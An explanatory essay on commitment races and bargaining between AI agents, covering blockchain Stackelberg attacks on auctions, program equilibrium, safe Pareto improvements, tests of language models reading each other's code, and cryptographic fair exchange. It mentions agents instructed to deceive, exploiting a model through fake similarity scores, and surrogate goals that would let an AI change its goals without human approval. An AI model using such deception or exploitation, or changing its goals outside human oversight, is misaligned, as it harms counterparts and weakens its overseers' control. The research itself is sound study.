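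Dutta finds that when the chance of being stuck is below 50 percent, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. At higher chances, deadlock is still possible, but an even split can also be stable because commitments are more reliable. If each party were 80 percent likely to be stuck, Ann's demand for $9 would bring her only $1.80 on average when she was stuck, so she would do better to ask for $5.

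People often don't know, when they make a demand, how hard it will be to back down from it. Dutta's example is the dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, nobody could tell whom the public would support. Hazare attracted so many supporters that he could not retreat without losing credibility, and the government, which had less to lose, backed down.

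Commitments needn't cause deadlock if both sides know from the start the penalties for backing down. In another of Dutta's models, a party pays a penalty for each dollar it gives up from its original demand. Suppose the penalty is $3 for Ann and $1 for Ben. In equilibrium they agree immediately, and Ann gets between $6 and $8.

Ann can't get $9, because Ben could respond by demanding $3. Backing down would then give him $1 minus a $2 penalty, so he would rather stand firm. Ann would back down, because she would get $7 minus a $6 penalty, which is still better than nothing. An extreme demand leaves the other side too little to make conceding worthwhile. But a party can still get more by raising its own penalty for backing down, so each side has a reason to do so.

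How long a commitment lasts also matters. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study bargainers who can make a new commitment when the old one wears off. The bargainers start with incompatible offers and reach a deal only once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms. Human commitments that fade with the next election or chief executive may therefore do less damage than commitments written in permanent code.

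### Does it help if Ben can't see clearly?

Ben might be misinformed about Ann's bet. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Suppose Ben gets a report of the number that Ann has bound herself to write, and 1 percent of reports are wrong. Before reading it, he is certain that she has bound herself to 5. If the report says 8, he concludes that it is wrong and still writes 5. Ann can foresee this, so she gains nothing by binding herself to 8. She chooses 5, as Ben expected.

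In the $10 division, this reasoning shows that the even split can be stable, but the unequal split can be just as stable. If Ben is equally certain that Ann has chosen 8, he writes 2 whatever he reads in the report. Noise removes the first mover's advantage more thoroughly in games where that player's favourite outcome would not be an equilibrium if both sides moved at once.

Bagwell's result also requires Ben to be completely certain of Ann's choice. In a reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) allowed the players to randomise. If Ann occasionally chooses a different number, a surprising report may be true, so Ben has a reason to heed it. They showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player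 Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to many players. They found that, apart from special cases, at least one of the outcomes possible without noise can still be approximately reached when there is a little noise.

The experimental evidence also favours the reply. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tests four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. Designers of bargaining procedures would be unwise to rely on slightly noisy signals to protect the slower party.

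### Contracts that undo an auction

On a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, there is hardly any confusion. Anyone can put a smart contract there, a program that can hold money and runs automatically. Everyone can read it, and the person who deployed it generally can't change it.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat deploying a contract as removing some of one's own future options. They note that deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract, which commits them to nothing. A contract can also refer to other people's contracts, so whoever goes first can commit to punishing anyone who doesn't deploy a particular contract in return. Researchers call this a Stackelberg attack, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a dominant firm that commits itself before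 its rival.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, show how such an attack can ruin an auction. Suppose two identical items are for sale, three bidders want one each, and winners pay what they bid. An item is worth $60 to the first bidder, $80 to the second and $100 to the third, and all three know these values. Normally the second and third bidders each offer just over $60, enough to outbid the first.

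Before the auction opens, the $100 bidder deploys a contract that commits it to bid two cents if both rivals bind themselves to bid one cent, and just over $60 as usual if they don't. If the rivals agree, the $100 bidder is sure to win an item, and each rival has an equal chance of getting the remaining one for a cent. The table ignores the cents.

| | Ordinary auction | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
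| $60 bidder's average gain | $0 | $30 |
| $80 bidder's average gain | $20 | $40 |
| $100 bidder's gain | $40 | $100 |
| Seller's revenue | $120 | $0 |

Both rivals do better by agreeing, so the seller loses almost everything. Sealing the bids would not help the seller, because the contracts fix them in advance. Ordinary bidders might try to collude in the same way, but each would be tempted to break its word and bid two or three cents, a temptation the contracts remove.

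The attack can also hurt other bidders. Suppose each item is worth $25 to one bidder, $50 to another and $75 to a third, and the $25 bidder deploys its contract first. It threatens to bid just over $50 unless the others comply. Nobody would believe this threat without the contract, because carrying it out would mean paying $50 for something worth $25 to the bidder. The $75 bidder can gain $25 by defying the threat or an average of $37.50 by entering the lottery, so it complies. It would have gained $50 if nobody had been able to deploy contracts.

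The attack needs at least three bidders with values that aren't too far apart, because a bidder who wants an item badly won't accept a lottery. An attacker can win over a few such bidders by promising each an item. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that in a large auction with values spread evenly at random, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber items by less than 53 percent. Bidders who dislike risk are harder to recruit. These results are theoretical and assume that bidders have a good idea of one another's values. The same method also works in theory against auctions where winners pay the highest losing bid, and against the mechanism that the Ethereum blockchain uses to set transaction fees. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes another Stackelberg attack, in a game where several vendors sell to one buyer.

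### One escrow that fails and one that holds

Escrow can have the same weakness. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, compared two escrow programs designed for the same purpose and found that prior commitments could disrupt only one.

The vulnerable program handles digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, and both parties put down deposits. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program compares the file with the fingerprint, and a buyer who complained falsely loses her deposit. In the usual trade, the good is worth 100 to the buyer and the price is 70. Suppose the deposit is 20. Before the trade begins, the seller commits to send a worthless file unless the buyer binds herself to dispute a genuine one. The buyer complies because she would gain nothing by refusing, whereas getting the good and losing her deposit still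 leaves her with a gain of 10, down from 30.

The seller doesn't profit from this, since he receives 70 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that the parties are slightly malicious and will hurt each other when they lose nothing by it. Because the attack relies on this assumption, it is less worrying than the one on auctions, though a seller could presumably use the same threat to extract something useful.

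The other program sends contested disputes to an outside judge who is sometimes wrong. A seller who provoked a false complaint would risk losing the case, so he has no reason to provoke one. The buyer would also lose too much for the threat to work.

Designers can check a procedure for this kind of weakness if it has only two parties and every move is visible. With more parties, or with hidden moves such as sealed bids, the calculation is intractable in general. Checking is made a little easier by the fact that a procedure that is safe when a certain number of parties can commit in advance is also safe when fewer can.

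### Can an AI agent bind itself?

A smart contract binds the money it holds, but not the agent that deployed it. Suppose Ann sends a software agent to the $10 division and shows Ben that its instructions are to write 8. Ann can change those instructions until the envelopes close, and a company that trains its own agents can retrain them. Ben can therefore bypass the agent and tell Ann that he is going to write 5, so they will both get nothing unless she changes the instructions. Ann is now like the friend who could call off the bet, and the bargaining has moved from the agents to their owners.

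Owners can make it harder for themselves to step in. Ann could start the agent so late that she has no time to react, or lock up $20 in a contract that returns it only if the agent writes 8. The locked money is convincing only up to its value, so $20 would mean little in a negotiation over $1 million. A company whose agents make thousands of deals could build a reputation for never overriding them. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it has future accidents to consider.

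Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that AI systems will find it easy to prove their intentions to each other. Systems built by current methods are opaque, and they may differ from one another much more than people do. People share an evolutionary history that equipped them to judge one another. Even if an agent rewrote itself so that others could read it, the others would struggle to rule out that it had first changed its surroundings, for example by leaving behind another program to undo its promise. Leskelä suggests that early advanced systems might be bad at committing themselves but superhuman at other things, and might improve later by redesigning themselves to be more transparent.

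These doubts apply mainly to broad promises about how an agent will behave in future. Writing 8 in an envelope is a single action. If a contract submits the demand itself, Ben doesn't have to understand the agent's mind, and neither Ann nor her agent can change the number. Commitments about conduct inside a fixed procedure are therefore probably among the easiest for software to make credible. (If Ben can predict the agent, it may not need to announce anything.)

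### A commitment that can come back

*Boomerang*, a protocol proposed online as a partial remedy for commitment races, would make every commitment tentative at first. The parties register their commitments on a shared system that timestamps them, such as a blockchain. Each commitment becomes final after a fixed delay, perhaps a minute. Before then, each party files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the party that registered later may make this decision depend on the other's.

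Suppose Ann registers a demand for $8 out of $10, and Ben registers the same demand one second later, before hearing about hers. In Schelling's story of the crossed letters, they would both get nothing. Under *Boomerang*, Ben can file the decision "if Ann keeps her demand, I withdraw mine". Ann keeps her demand, so Ben's is withdrawn and he gets the remaining $2.

The decisions have to stay secret until the delay ends, or the parties would race to announce them. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so Ann would be foolish to tell Ben that she has decided to stand firm. Another rule lets the parties look for a better deal during the delay. Ben can propose one and allow Ann to withdraw her demand, provided he goes through with it.

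*Boomerang* would prevent some deadlocks, but it would still reward speed. Suppose again that Ann and Ben get $5 each if neither binds, and that each is equally likely to register first. If both bind to $8, the first to register gets $8 and the other gets $2, for an average of $5, compared with the equilibrium average of $3.20 without the protocol. But because a late commitment no longer risks a deadlock, each now gets $3 more on average by binding, whatever the other does. Both would therefore bind, and an agent with a faster connection would get $8 every time.

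The proposal lists several other weaknesses. An agent that registered second might still refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent might also get around the secrecy rule by stating its decision publicly and paying a trusted intermediary to file it. The proposal describes adoption as the hardest part, because commitments made outside the shared system would have to be more expensive or less credible than those made within it.

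A commenter objected that whoever commits first would rather use an irrevocable commitment elsewhere. Another replied that the first party loses nothing by staying, because its commitment becomes final before the other's. The reply seems right about the first party, but the second has a strong reason to leave. During the minute when Ann's demand is tentative, Ben can deploy an ordinary smart contract that immediately binds him to demanding $8. When Ann sees it, her best response is to withdraw her demand and accept $2. A tentative period therefore needs some way to punish or ignore commitments made elsewhere, much as labour law needed a Board to rule against General Electric. *Boomerang* suggests that the participants could impose penalties together, though each would prefer to leave that to the others. It also recommends adopting the protocol early, before agents know which of them will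 be fastest.

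## What changes when the bargainers can predict each other?

*Boomerang* keeps each party's decision sealed until the delay ends, but the seal can't hide a decision from an opponent who can predict it. Suppose Ann sends a software agent to the $10 division and Ben has a copy of it. He runs the copy on the same inputs, sees it write 8, and writes 2. He can do this even if nobody opens Ann's envelope and the neutral party follows the rules.

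Ben may not need the code. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study bargaining games in which an agent tries to predict an unfamiliar counterpart's next decision from a few earlier dealings, without knowing the counterpart's language model or instructions.

### Whose choice depends on whose?

When bargainers can predict each other, it matters much less who chooses first. Suppose Ben seals his envelope on Monday and Ann's agent writes its number on Thursday. If Ben wrote 2 because he predicted that the agent would write 8, Ann gets the advantage of going first even though her agent wrote second. The two demands are simultaneous only if neither choice depends on a prediction of the other.

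Ben's skill at prediction hurts him. Ann can safely demand $8 because she knows he will foresee it and give way. He would do better to delete his copy of her agent, provided she knew he had done so.

In a sealed tender, by contrast, the predictable party loses. Suppose a builder's program always bids $95,000 for the bridge repair. A rival with a copy of the program bids $94,999 and wins. The builder can prevent this by having the program pick a bid at random between $90,000 and $100,000, so the rival knows the rule but not the bid. If the rival's costs are $85,000, its best bid is now $92,500, and the builder wins a quarter of the time. The random number has to come from a source the rival can't copy, such as electrical noise in the builder's own hardware.

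Randomness doesn't help Ben in the same way, because it can hide only his own number. His trouble comes from foreseeing Ann's number, which she has no wish to hide.

Private information can also protect an offer. If a buyer supplies its value separately from its agent's code, a seller who reads the code learns how the agent turns a value into a bid, but not the value itself. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, each side already knows the other's rule for setting offers, so reading the code reveals nothing new.

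If the seller can compute the buyer's exact bid, the bid becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the earlier example, a buyer with a value of $50 bids $41.67 and a seller with a cost of $30 asks $45, so they miss a worthwhile deal. A seller who foresees the bid asks for exactly $41.67, and they trade. But a buyer who expects this will bid only half of its value, $25, and the deal is lost again. The average gain from trade falls from 9/64 to 1/8, as it does when one side opens Ring's online procedure.

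### An arbitrator both sides can predict

The baseball player and his club were $5 million apart, about 2.5 times the $2 million standard deviation of the arbitrators' likely figure. If the arbitrator were a program that both sides could run on the case file, they might be uncertain only about the effect of a few late documents. If that cut the standard deviation to $100,000, the gap would shrink to about $250,000, and if no uncertainty remained, they would not need a hearing.

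The player does badly if only the club can make the prediction. Suppose the arbitrator's figure is $10.8 million and the player, who doesn't know this, asks for $12.5 million as before. His demand is $1.7 million above the arbitrator's figure, so the club wins with any offer above $9.1 million.

If both parties can predict the arbitrator's decision, they will fight over which arbitrator to use. If one program would set the salary at $9 million and another at $11 million, choosing between them is the same as choosing the salary, so the claiming problem returns. New Jersey's method of striking names from a random list would handle this fairly well. Suppose the seven candidates would pick $7 million, $8 million and so on, up to $13 million. The player strikes the three lowest, the club strikes the three highest, and the $10 million candidate remains. But the parties would then have a strong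 incentive to influence which candidates get onto the list.

Agreeing on the arbitrator before any dispute arises should also help, but perhaps less than it does with human arbitrators. An early clause is easy to agree on because neither side knows whom the arbitrator will favour. A company that can run an arbitration program on thousands of imaginary disputes before signing will find out whether it tends to favour suppliers or customers, which would reduce that shared ignorance.

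### Programs that read each other

Prediction also makes new kinds of agreement possible, including one that solves the delivery problem without a court or an escrow holder. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which the players submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe his solution to the prisoner's dilemma in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

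In the trade at a price of 70, cooperating means delivering the good or paying for it. If both parties submit this program, the codes match and each gains 30. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's program keeps the money, and the seller can do no better than zero. The buyer faces the same choice, so neither gains by switching programs. The pair of programs is therefore a program equilibrium, and neither party has to perform first. This result assumes that the programs on display are the ones that will run, and that they control the good and the money.

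Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make both defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever like the two towns with matching promises. A result in logic called Löb's theorem explains why. It says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

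The same logic can lead programs that sound friendlier to defect. Suppose two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect. If "both programs defect" were provable, each would find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes programs of both kinds in a library of eight and works out what each pair does when the programs have enough time to search for proofs.

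Searching for proofs is slow, and a faster method is to run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each program should, with a small probability, say 5 percent, cooperate without running the other. The chain of simulations then stops after about 20 steps on average, at a cooperative move that every program in the chain copies.

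Some tournament entrants have used cruder tricks. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament where many people's programs cooperated if they found text in the opponent's program that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". A program that defects can include the same text, and Filan admitted that the trick doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it. But he thought such tricks could be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation on its opponent.

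### Too many stable deals

Kalai and colleagues generalised the idea in 2010 with their "commitment folk theorem". Conditional commitments can sustain any outcome the players can jointly produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure even if the others tried to punish it.

That leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. If Ben's program always writes 10, Ann gets nothing whatever she writes, so Ben can hold her to zero, and she can do the same to him. Programs can therefore sustain a split of $5 each, $8 for Ann and $2 for Ben, or even a wasteful $3 each. To sustain the $8 and $2 split, Ann's program writes 8 and Ben's writes 2 if each finds the program it expects, and otherwise each writes 10, so neither owner can gain by submitting a different program.

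Even with the price fixed at 70, the two sides can haggle again, now over how often the seller delivers. Suppose the buyer's program always pays, while the seller's delivers three times out of four, using a random draw that both can check. The seller gains 40 on average and the buyer gains 5. The buyer would much prefer that the seller always deliver, but 5 is better than nothing, so this too can be a program equilibrium.

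The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the parties reach. If Ann's program cooperates only on an $8–$2 split and Ben's only on an even one, each program treats the other as a defector, and Ann and Ben both get nothing. Transparent programs can enforce a deal that Ann and Ben have already chosen, but they don't help them choose one.

### Revealing a secret only to a safe counterpart

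Private information is a separate obstacle. DiGiovanni and Clifton address it by letting programs attach conditions to what they reveal as well as to what they do. They adapt an example about two countries on the verge of war, which is easier to follow with made-up numbers.

Countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A strong B would have an 80 percent chance of winning, and a weak B a 20 percent chance. A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is weak. A strong B expects 70 from a war and a weak B expects 10. A could offer 70, which B would accept in either case, and keep 30. Or it could offer 10, which only a weak B would accept. A then keeps 90 if B is weak and gets 10 from a war if B is strong, an average of 74. So A makes the low offer, and they fight if B is strong.

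If B is strong, it would like to prove this by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which A could then attack, so B may prefer war.

With conditional disclosure, B submits a program that admits the inspectors only if A's program will offer 75 to a strong B and not exploit the weak point. A agrees because it would keep 25 against a strong B, compared with 10 from fighting, and it can still offer 10 to a weak B. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that arrangements like this can sustain any feasible outcome in which each party, given what it privately knows, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it.

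This avoids the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem places on bargaining between a buyer and a seller. The seller with a cost of $30 and the buyer with a value of $50 can reveal these numbers to each other and trade at $40. The theorem applies to parties who could misstate their numbers, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that anything a party discloses is true.

That is a strong assumption for most purchases. An agent can prove which number its owner typed in, but not that the owner was honest. A buyer who values the object at $50 can tell the agent $35. The method works much better for facts that someone can check, such as a bank balance or a stock of weapons, than for how badly someone wants a house. DiGiovanni and Clifton also said that existing systems could not yet provide the necessary transparency and powers of commitment when they wrote.

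Disclosure also doesn't determine how A and B divide the gains. Both would gain if a strong B got 75, but they would also gain if it got 71 or 89.

### Does refusing unfair demands end the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Suppose Ann demands $6 of the $10, and Ben can only accept or leave both with nothing. If Ben considers $5 fair, Yudkowsky would have him accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Ann then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so she would have done better to ask for $5. The same rule works for any larger demand, as the table shows. In each row after the first, Ben accepts slightly less often than stated.

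| Ann demands | Chance that Ben accepts | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Ann can't get around Ben's rule by binding herself earlier, because his answer depends only on the size of her demand. If she can predict his rule, she has no reason to ask for more than $5, so no deal fails. Her ability to predict him now protects him, whereas it let her exploit him when he always gave the best reply.

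If Ann demands more anyway, some deals fail, one in six at $6 and three in eight at $8. This can happen without malice. If Ann sincerely believes she deserves $6, perhaps because she did more of the work, they still lose a sixth of their deals.

Some demanders may also ignore the incentive. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents have a reason to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. Ben wants to set his policy without adjusting it to Ann's demand, so that she will adapt to him, and Ann has the same reason to set her demand without adjusting it to his policy. If she does so without considering how he would respond, his refusals punish her but don't deter the demand. DiGiovanni also sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to arrive at the same idea of fairness.

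How much this matters depends on how many demanders respond to Ben's policy. Suppose some predict it before choosing their demand, and the others demand $8 whatever he does. If Ben always gives in, everyone demands $8 and he gets $2. If he follows Yudkowsky's rule, he gets $5 from those who respond and an average of $1.25 from the others. The rule is better for him if more than a fifth of demanders respond.

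The small margin in the rule is a weakness, though. Ann loses almost nothing on average by demanding $8 from someone like Ben, and she gains $3 whenever she meets someone who always gives in. If one counterpart in ten always gives in, people like Ben would have to accept $8 demands less than about 58 percent of the time to make $5 the better choice for her. Deterring someone who hopes to meet such a counterpart therefore takes more failed deals than deterring someone who knows exactly whom she is facing.

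Kokotajlo replied that agents worth calling rational would probably handle all this well, but that he wasn't confident the systems people build would be like that. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to arguments that treat this as settled.

Another suggestion is that agents refuse to look at each other until they have committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) need not hurry, because it faces only two deadlines and neither is urgent. It must commit before it simulates its rival and reads the rival's commitment, and before it has spent so much computing power on the decision that its rival can no longer simulate it.

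In the post's example, two such agents each claim a share of a pie without seeing the other's claim, and each destroys part of the other's share if the claims overlap. If both claim 51 percent, both end up with 47 percent, so a small misjudgement makes them lose a little instead of everything.

The author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception to its commitment for any rival that committed before the rival could know about the exception, and yield to it. This seems harmless because the exception can't have encouraged those rivals, but if agents commonly reason this way, committing blindly to a large demand becomes advantageous after all. The author also came to doubt whether an agent can think carefully about what to commit to without imagining its rival.

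### Making failed bargains less costly

Some researchers look for ways to limit the damage when demands clash, setting aside the question of what is fair. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it as a function f that turns each pair of programs p into a new pair f(p). For every p, each player's payoff must be at least as high under f(p) as under p, and for at least one p, some player's payoff must be higher.

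The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published an agenda for work on these improvements in April 2026. In one of its examples, a simulated war, two agents make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if the demands clash, they honour the result of a simulation instead of fighting. In another, an agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, which is a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original. A blackmailer then does better to threaten the new goal, and if it carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally valued. The successor has to give in to these threats as often as it would have given in to threats against the original goal, or the blackmailer will go back to threatening the original.

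Neither method requires the agents to agree on a fair split. But reducing the loss when demands conflict can encourage agents to demand more. In the game where Ann and Ben each choose whether to bind themselves to demanding $8, both bind 36 percent of the time in equilibrium, and each gets $3.20 on average. Suppose their programs add a clause that gives each of them $2 when both have bound, the same amount either would have got by giving in. If they bind as often as before, their average rises to $3.92.

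But if the bargainers know about the clause beforehand, binding is no longer dangerous. A bargainer who binds earns $8 against a flexible opponent and $2 against a bound one, while one who stays flexible earns $5 and $2 in the same cases. Both may therefore bind every time and end up with $2 each, which is worse than having no clause.

The agenda discusses this risk and two conditions that might prevent it. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand as if its counterpart had not joined the scheme. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, and requires the demand to be the same as if the agent had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60 percent from everybody meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the scheme was unavailable.

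*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded fully. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that these results assume the agents commit independently of each other, can check what a counterpart would have done in other circumstances, and don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would create a new but probably less dangerous bargaining problem.

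The group expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, but it worries that earlier systems, or the people running them, will make crude commitments that rule these methods out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. The group plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

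### How well do language models read each other?

Until recently, nearly all of this was theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict behaviour from code. They asked each model whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the programs' names and comments removed, and 84 percent when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

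These programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. A seller deciding whether to trust a buyer's code would have to worry that it was written to deceive. In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for ten rounds of play, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive tried feints and exploited their opponents more often, but did not score substantially better than the agents they faced.

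An agent can also predict a counterpart by assuming that the counterpart thinks the way it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma along with a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar the other player was. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine switched from always defecting to always cooperating when the score reached somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, its highest rate, and never at 100 percent.

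The two towns with the polluted lake show why similarity might matter. If both build, each gains 1. A town that backs out gains 2 if the other still builds and nothing if the other backs out too. If the chance that the other town would also back out is b, backing out gains 2(1 − b) on average, so building is at least as good if b is at least 50 percent. Kundu and colleagues built a model of this kind and found that the language models' reasoning often resembled it.

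Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, one's own choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do. Under causal decision theory, the similarity is irrelevant because one town's choice doesn't cause the other's, so a town should defect even against an exact copy. Training can apparently shift a model's views on this. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 favored causal decision theory more after training on such dilemmas, even in abstract discussion.

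Whether a model cooperates seems to depend on whether the other player's choices match its own, not on who that player is. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves.

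But models can expect agreement without predicting it accurately. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, some models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. An opponent could exploit such a model by supplying a high score and then defecting. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players. Language models can currently read a fair amount of strategic code, but their willingness to trust a supposed twin is weak evidence that the trust is justified.

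## What can replace the trusted neutral party between AI agents?

Agents that can't rely on their judgments of each other still need someone to keep their offers secret, hold their money and settle their disputes. A clerk, a bank or a human arbitrator can do this for a house sale, but not for two programs that make a thousand trades an hour at a few cents a trade. Cryptographers have looked for substitutes since about 1980. Some of their methods use mathematics to do part of the neutral party's work, while others give the work to a machine that neither side controls.

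### Sealing an offer without a clerk

The clerk who keeps sealed offers is the easiest to replace. A hash function turns any text into a short string. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody can feasibly work backwards or find another text that gives the same string. Ann and Ben can use one to divide their $10:

1. Ann chooses a demand and a long random number, and publishes the hash of the two together.
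2. Ben does the same with his own demand and random number.
3. Once both hashes are public, each of them publishes the demand and the random number.
4. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check that neither demand has changed.

This procedure is called commit-and-reveal. The hash hides Ann's demand and stops her from changing it later. Without the random number, Ben could hash all 1,001 possible demands in whole cents from $0 to $10 and see which one matched her hash.

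The weak point is opening the commitments, because whoever opens second has already seen the other's demand. Suppose Ann asked for $3 and opens first. Ben asked for $5 and now sees that he could have had $7, so he claims to have lost his random number and proposes starting again.

A deposit and a time limit make this unprofitable. If each agent deposits $10 beforehand and forfeits it by failing to open within an hour, Ben would lose more by refusing than he could gain. But the rule also punishes an honest agent whose connection fails, and if the forfeited money goes to Ann, she has a reason to jam Ben's connection. Someone also has to hold the deposits and check whether the deadline has passed.

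Commit-and-reveal protects only secrets that their owners want to keep, as Goharshady pointed out in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (2021). A bidder in an auction wants to hide its bid, but if Ann has committed to $8, she wants Ben to know, and she can prove it by sending him her random number. To deter this, the rules could let Ben collect her deposit if he submits that number early. Ann could get around this with another version of her bet, in which she locks up money she loses unless her hash opens to $8.

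### Why two parties can't guarantee a fair swap

Suppose a seller has the key to a locked file, a buyer has a signed electronic cheque, and they want to swap by sending messages. A fair exchange gives both what they were promised or gives neither anything useful. In 1980 the computer scientists Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued that two parties can't guarantee this without a third party they both trust.

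Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain the reasoning in *Fair Exchange*. Messages travel one at a time. Suppose the ninth message, which the seller sends, is the first that lets the buyer work out the key. That message can't also give the seller the cheque. If the seller gets the cheque earlier, the seller can stop after the eighth message and keep both the key and the cheque. If the seller is due to get it later, the buyer can stop after the ninth and keep both.

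Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a related result in 1999 that holds even if nobody cheats. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, a party can't tell whether its partner has crashed or is just slow. Theorists already knew that computers in this position can't be sure of reaching agreement if one of them might crash. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a method of fair exchange would guarantee agreement, so no such method exists.

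These results apply however fast or clever the agents are. They also apply to programs that read each other's code, because something still has to run the programs and hand over the good and the money.

The results still allow exchanges that are safe as long as both sides follow their own interests. In Torabi Dashti and Mauw's example, a taxi passenger tears a 100-euro note in half and gives one half to the driver before the trip. The driver has to finish the trip to get the other half. The passenger gains nothing by keeping that half, though a spiteful passenger could keep it anyway.

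### Releasing a secret bit by bit

Even and Yacobi's argument applies when a single message takes a party from knowing nothing useful to knowing everything. In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985) avoided such a message by settling for a weaker guarantee, that at every stage the two sides would need about the same amount of computing to work out each other's signatures.

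Suppose each side needs a 100-bit key from the other, and they take turns revealing one bit. After each has revealed 60 bits, either side would have to try up to about a trillion combinations to find the 40 it is missing. A party that stops just after receiving a bit is one bit ahead, so it has half as many combinations left to try as the other. Taking turns this way also deals with the last-batch problem of prisoner exchanges, because a party missing only one bit can try both values.

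One side might cheat by sending false bits. To prevent this, each side prepares, say, 20 pairs of keys, and the other side needs both keys from any one pair. Before the gradual release starts, each side receives one complete key from every pair, chosen at random, without the sender learning which. To cheat undetected, the sender has to falsify the other key in all 20 pairs and send the correct bits of every key the receiver already has. The chance of guessing right for all 20 pairs is about one in a million.

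The method assumes that the two sides have similar computing power, which is doubtful for AI agents with very different owners. If the seller's computers are 1,000 times as fast as the buyer's, the seller can stop when it needs one more day of computing, and the buyer would then need nearly three years.

### Calling the neutral party only when something goes wrong

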